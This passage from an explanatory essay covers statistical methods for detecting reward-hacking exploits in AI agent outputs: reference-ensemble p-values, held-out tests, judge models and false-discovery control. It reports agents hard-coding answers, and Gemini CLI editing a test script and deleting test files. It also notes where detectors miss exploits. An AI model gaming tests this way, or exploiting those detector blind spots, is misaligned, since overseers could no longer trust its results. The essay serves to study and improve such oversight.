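Suppose a program passes all the visible tests but only 40 percent of the hidden ones, a gap of 60 percentage points. If 4 of 999 reference programs have a gap at least as large, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. An exceptional program that passes every test in both sets has no gap, so this comparison won't flag it, even if its running time or method is an extreme outlier.

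The reference gaps are needed because even programs that don't exploit the tests have gaps, since some hidden tests are harder than the visible ones and some are wrong. A fixed cutoff would treat an easy task and a badly tested one alike.

Selection complicates the comparison because, in the earlier model where the score is quality plus an equally variable error, outputs with high scores tend to have large errors and therefore large gaps. If the second measure is quality plus a separate, equally variable error, an output with a score of 4.37, at the edge of the top 0.1 percent, has an expected second measure of about 2.19. The table compares an honest output whose second measure is 2.0 with an exploit whose second measure is −0.5.

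| Output | Gap | *p*, compared with all reference outputs | *p*, compared with equally high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, after selection | 2.37 | 0.047 | 0.44 |
| Exploit | 4.87 | 0.0003 | 0.014 |

In the middle column, the honest output looks suspicious at a threshold of 0.05, but only because it was picked for its score. The last column corrects this by comparing each output only with others that scored as high. The exploit still stands out, but less strongly.

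An analyst may have to draw a very large number of reference outputs to find enough with such high scores. The alternative is to estimate how the second measure changes with the score in ordinary outputs, then extrapolate to higher scores. This is risky because the relation is most likely to break down at very high scores.

### Four ways to catch a hard-coded program

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues measured error rates for held-out tests, a check for changes to the test files, and judge models that read the problem and the finished program. They reviewed 27 cases by hand, including every case that any detector had flagged as a possible exploit.

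**Held-out tests.** This detector flags a program that passes every visible test but fails at least one hidden test. It flagged 14 programs across the three commercial agents. Seven were exploits, and three were heuristics, which work for many inputs without solving the problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Each of those four failed only one hidden test, so a rule that required two failures would have cleared them.

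The detector missed seven exploits listed in the paper's tables, as many as it caught. Four of the seven passed all the hidden tests, including the correct program that Gemini CLI submitted after editing the test script. The other three of the seven failed even some visible tests, which can happen when an agent hard-codes only a few answers. A search limited to programs with full marks would miss those three.

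Only Gemini CLI changed test files. Besides the edit to the test script, it deleted test files five or six times (the paper gives both numbers), apparently because it had learned in training to clean up after itself. It deleted them after passing the tests, and the programs in those cases were all correct. The detector for changed test files therefore found real tampering, but no program that owed its score to the tampering. It can't detect hard-coded answers.

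Seven models judged the 308 programs by Claude Code and Codex. On problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. On the nine problems with faulty tests, every judge missed two or three exploits and raised one or two false alarms. Two of GPT-5's three false alarms were for programs that calculated the right answer and then hard-coded the number of decimals the tests demanded. Both of its misses involved a problem with an incorrect test, which the judges couldn't see.

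Gabor and colleagues report that GPT-5 had a false-positive rate of 1 percent and missed 2 of 12 exploits (16.7 percent). Their other tables add up to only 11 exploits for these two agents, so the miss rate may be slightly higher.

Human reviewers decided which flags were correct, so their error rate is unknown. They spot-checked some programs that no detector had flagged, but an exploit that every detector missed would probably not appear in the results. They also had to decide what to count as an exploit. GPT-5 classified 4.5 percent of Claude Code's programs as exploits, or 25.3 percent if heuristics are included.

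Judge models were the best automated detectors here, but short contest programs are easy to read. Gabor and colleagues point out that judges did much worse in *ImpossibleBench* on repairs to real software.

### How well detectors transfer

Quan and colleagues tested judge models on a wider range of exploits. RH-Detect combines 92,761 rows from eleven datasets, but the accuracy figures come from only 5,021 outputs in six of them. About half of those outputs are exploits. The six judges were mostly small or inexpensive models. The best, Qwen 3.5 Flash, rated a random exploit more suspicious than a random honest output 96 percent of the time, and the worst, GPT-5 Nano, did so 82 percent of the time.

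The judges did worse on MALT and TRACE, two datasets that contain long runs in which agents use tools. The four strongest judges with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on these than on the other datasets, and the share of exploits they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets also differ in length, labeling and type of exploit, so tool use may not be the cause.

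Accuracy also depended on what the judge saw. Removing the agent's reasoning from the record helped a small Qwen model but made Qwen 3.5 Flash worse. When the researchers trained the small model on five datasets and tested it on the sixth, its performance improved on five of the six test datasets. On the other, it fell from 0.87 to 0.73, on the same scale where guessing gives 0.5.

A developer therefore can't assume that a detector's error rates will carry over to new tasks. A reference ensemble could help with false alarms. The analyst would use the judge's suspicion rating as the label and rank the suspect output against reference outputs for the same task. If the judge gives every program for that task a high rating, a high rating would no longer count against the suspect output. Quan and colleagues did not try this.

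### When exploits are rare

Half of the outputs in RH-Detect are exploits, but in ordinary use the share may be closer to 1 percent. At that share, a flagged output is much less likely to be an exploit. The third column of the table is calculated from each judge's accuracy and false-positive rate, and the last two columns are derived from it.

| Judge | Honest outputs flagged | Exploits caught | Flags that are correct in RH-Detect | Flags that are correct if 1% are exploits |
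|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2.2% | 89% | 98% | 29% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3.5% | 90% | 96% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.4% | 86% | 93% | 12% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 35.3% | 85% | 72% | 2% |

The same thing happens with figures from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which Gabor and colleagues cite. METR found exploits in 18 of 789 attempts, with a false-positive rate of 4.6 percent and a miss rate of 16.7 percent. These rates imply about 15 correct flags and 35 false ones.

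A strict rank test does better because its threshold directly limits false positives. If 1 percent of 100,000 outputs are exploits, a test with a power of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.001 flags 600 of the 1,000 exploits and 99 of the 99,000 honest outputs, so about 86 percent of its flags are correct.

Now suppose that another 2 percent of the outputs are honest but exceptional, and the test flags them as often as exploits.

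| Type of output | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| Honest and exceptional | 2,000 | 60% | 1,200 |
| Honest and ordinary | 97,000 | 0.1% | 97 |

Only 600 of the 1,897 flags, or about 32 percent, are now exploits. The test still works as designed, with a false-positive rate of 0.001 for ordinary draws from the reference model, but that rate does not apply to exceptional outputs.

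A second measure could fix this, but a stricter threshold wouldn't if exceptional outputs are as extreme as exploits. Suppose the second measure confirms 90 percent of the flagged exploits and clears 95 percent of the flagged honest work. About 540 exploits and 65 honest outputs would remain flagged, so 89 percent of the flags would be correct again, though 60 more exploits would be missed.

### Thousands of tests at once

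An analyst who tests 100,000 honest outputs at a threshold of 0.001 should expect about 100 false alarms. One remedy is the Bonferroni correction. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5 percent, it divides 0.05 by the 100,000 tests and flags an output only if its p-value is at most one in two million. The analyst would need about two million reference outputs per task to get a p-value that small.

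A few false alarms are usually tolerable if most flags are right. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are false, and Benjamini and Hochberg published a simple way to control it in 1995.

1. Choose an acceptable rate *q*, and sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *kq/m*.
3. Flag the outputs with the *k* smallest p-values.

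In the first example above, 699 outputs have a p-value of at most 0.001. With *q* = 0.15, the limit for the 699th is 699 × 0.15/100,000, or 0.00105, so the procedure flags them all. The true share of false alarms among them is 99/699, or 14 percent, which is within the guaranteed 15 percent. The guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence.

The number of reference outputs still matters. With 999 for each task, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. If the procedure tests about 100,000 outputs at *q* = 0.15, it flags nothing unless at least 667 of them reach that value, so it would miss a handful of exploits among otherwise honest outputs.

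The procedure controls only one kind of error, which is flagging ordinary draws from the reference model. In the example with exceptional work, 1,897 outputs have a p-value of at most 0.001. The analyst could now set *q* at 0.06 and still flag all of them, which looks like a better result than before. Only 97 of the flags, about 5 percent, are ordinary draws, but 68 percent are honest outputs. As the agents produce more exceptional work, the apparent error rate falls and the share of honest outputs among the flags rises.

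### More samples of the wrong thing

A larger ensemble gives a more precise estimate of the reference distribution, but it doesn't make that distribution the right comparison. Suppose a reference model solves a hard task honestly once in 2,000 attempts, while a new agent solves it honestly 30 percent of the time. Suppose also that an analyst flags any solution with a p-value of 0.001 or less.

With 99 reference outputs, the p-value can't go below 0.01, so the test never flags the agent's honest solutions. With 999, it flags them if no reference attempt succeeded, which happens 61 percent of the time. With 99,999, the p-value is almost always close to 0.0005, and the test flags practically every honest solution. The test on the larger ensemble correctly shows that the agent is better than the reference model, but the analyst may have known that already.

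Voting maps have the same problem. Drawing more maps would not have removed the skew in Barber's 50,000-map Utah ensemble, because the sampler treated Salt Lake County differently from every other county.

### One output or a whole group

Showing that a group of outputs is abnormal is often easier than identifying which ones are. Suppose an analyst has one output from a new agent for each of 2,000 tasks. For each output, the analyst computes the gap between the score and a second measure, then ranks it against the gaps of reference outputs for the same task to get a p-value. If the agent's gaps were like the reference model's, about 5 percent of the p-values, or 100, would be 0.05 or lower, but the analyst finds 160.

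The standard deviation of that count is about 10, so an excess of 60 is overwhelming evidence that the agent's gaps tend to be larger. But around 100 of the 160 outputs would probably have been counted anyway, and the p-values can't be used to identify the other 60, so rejecting all 160 would mean throwing out mostly ordinary work.

The group test also needs far fewer reference outputs per task, 19 for a p-value of 0.05 compared with 999 for a p-value of 0.001. It suits a developer who wants to know whether a round of training has taught an agent to exploit its evaluator, because the developer can fix the evaluator or undo the training without identifying each exploit.

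A group test can't replace tests of single outputs. If an agent cheats once in 2,000 tasks, the count of low p-values rises by at most one, which is too small a change for any group test to detect. Anyone about to rely on that one output would need a second measure of its quality or a person to read it.
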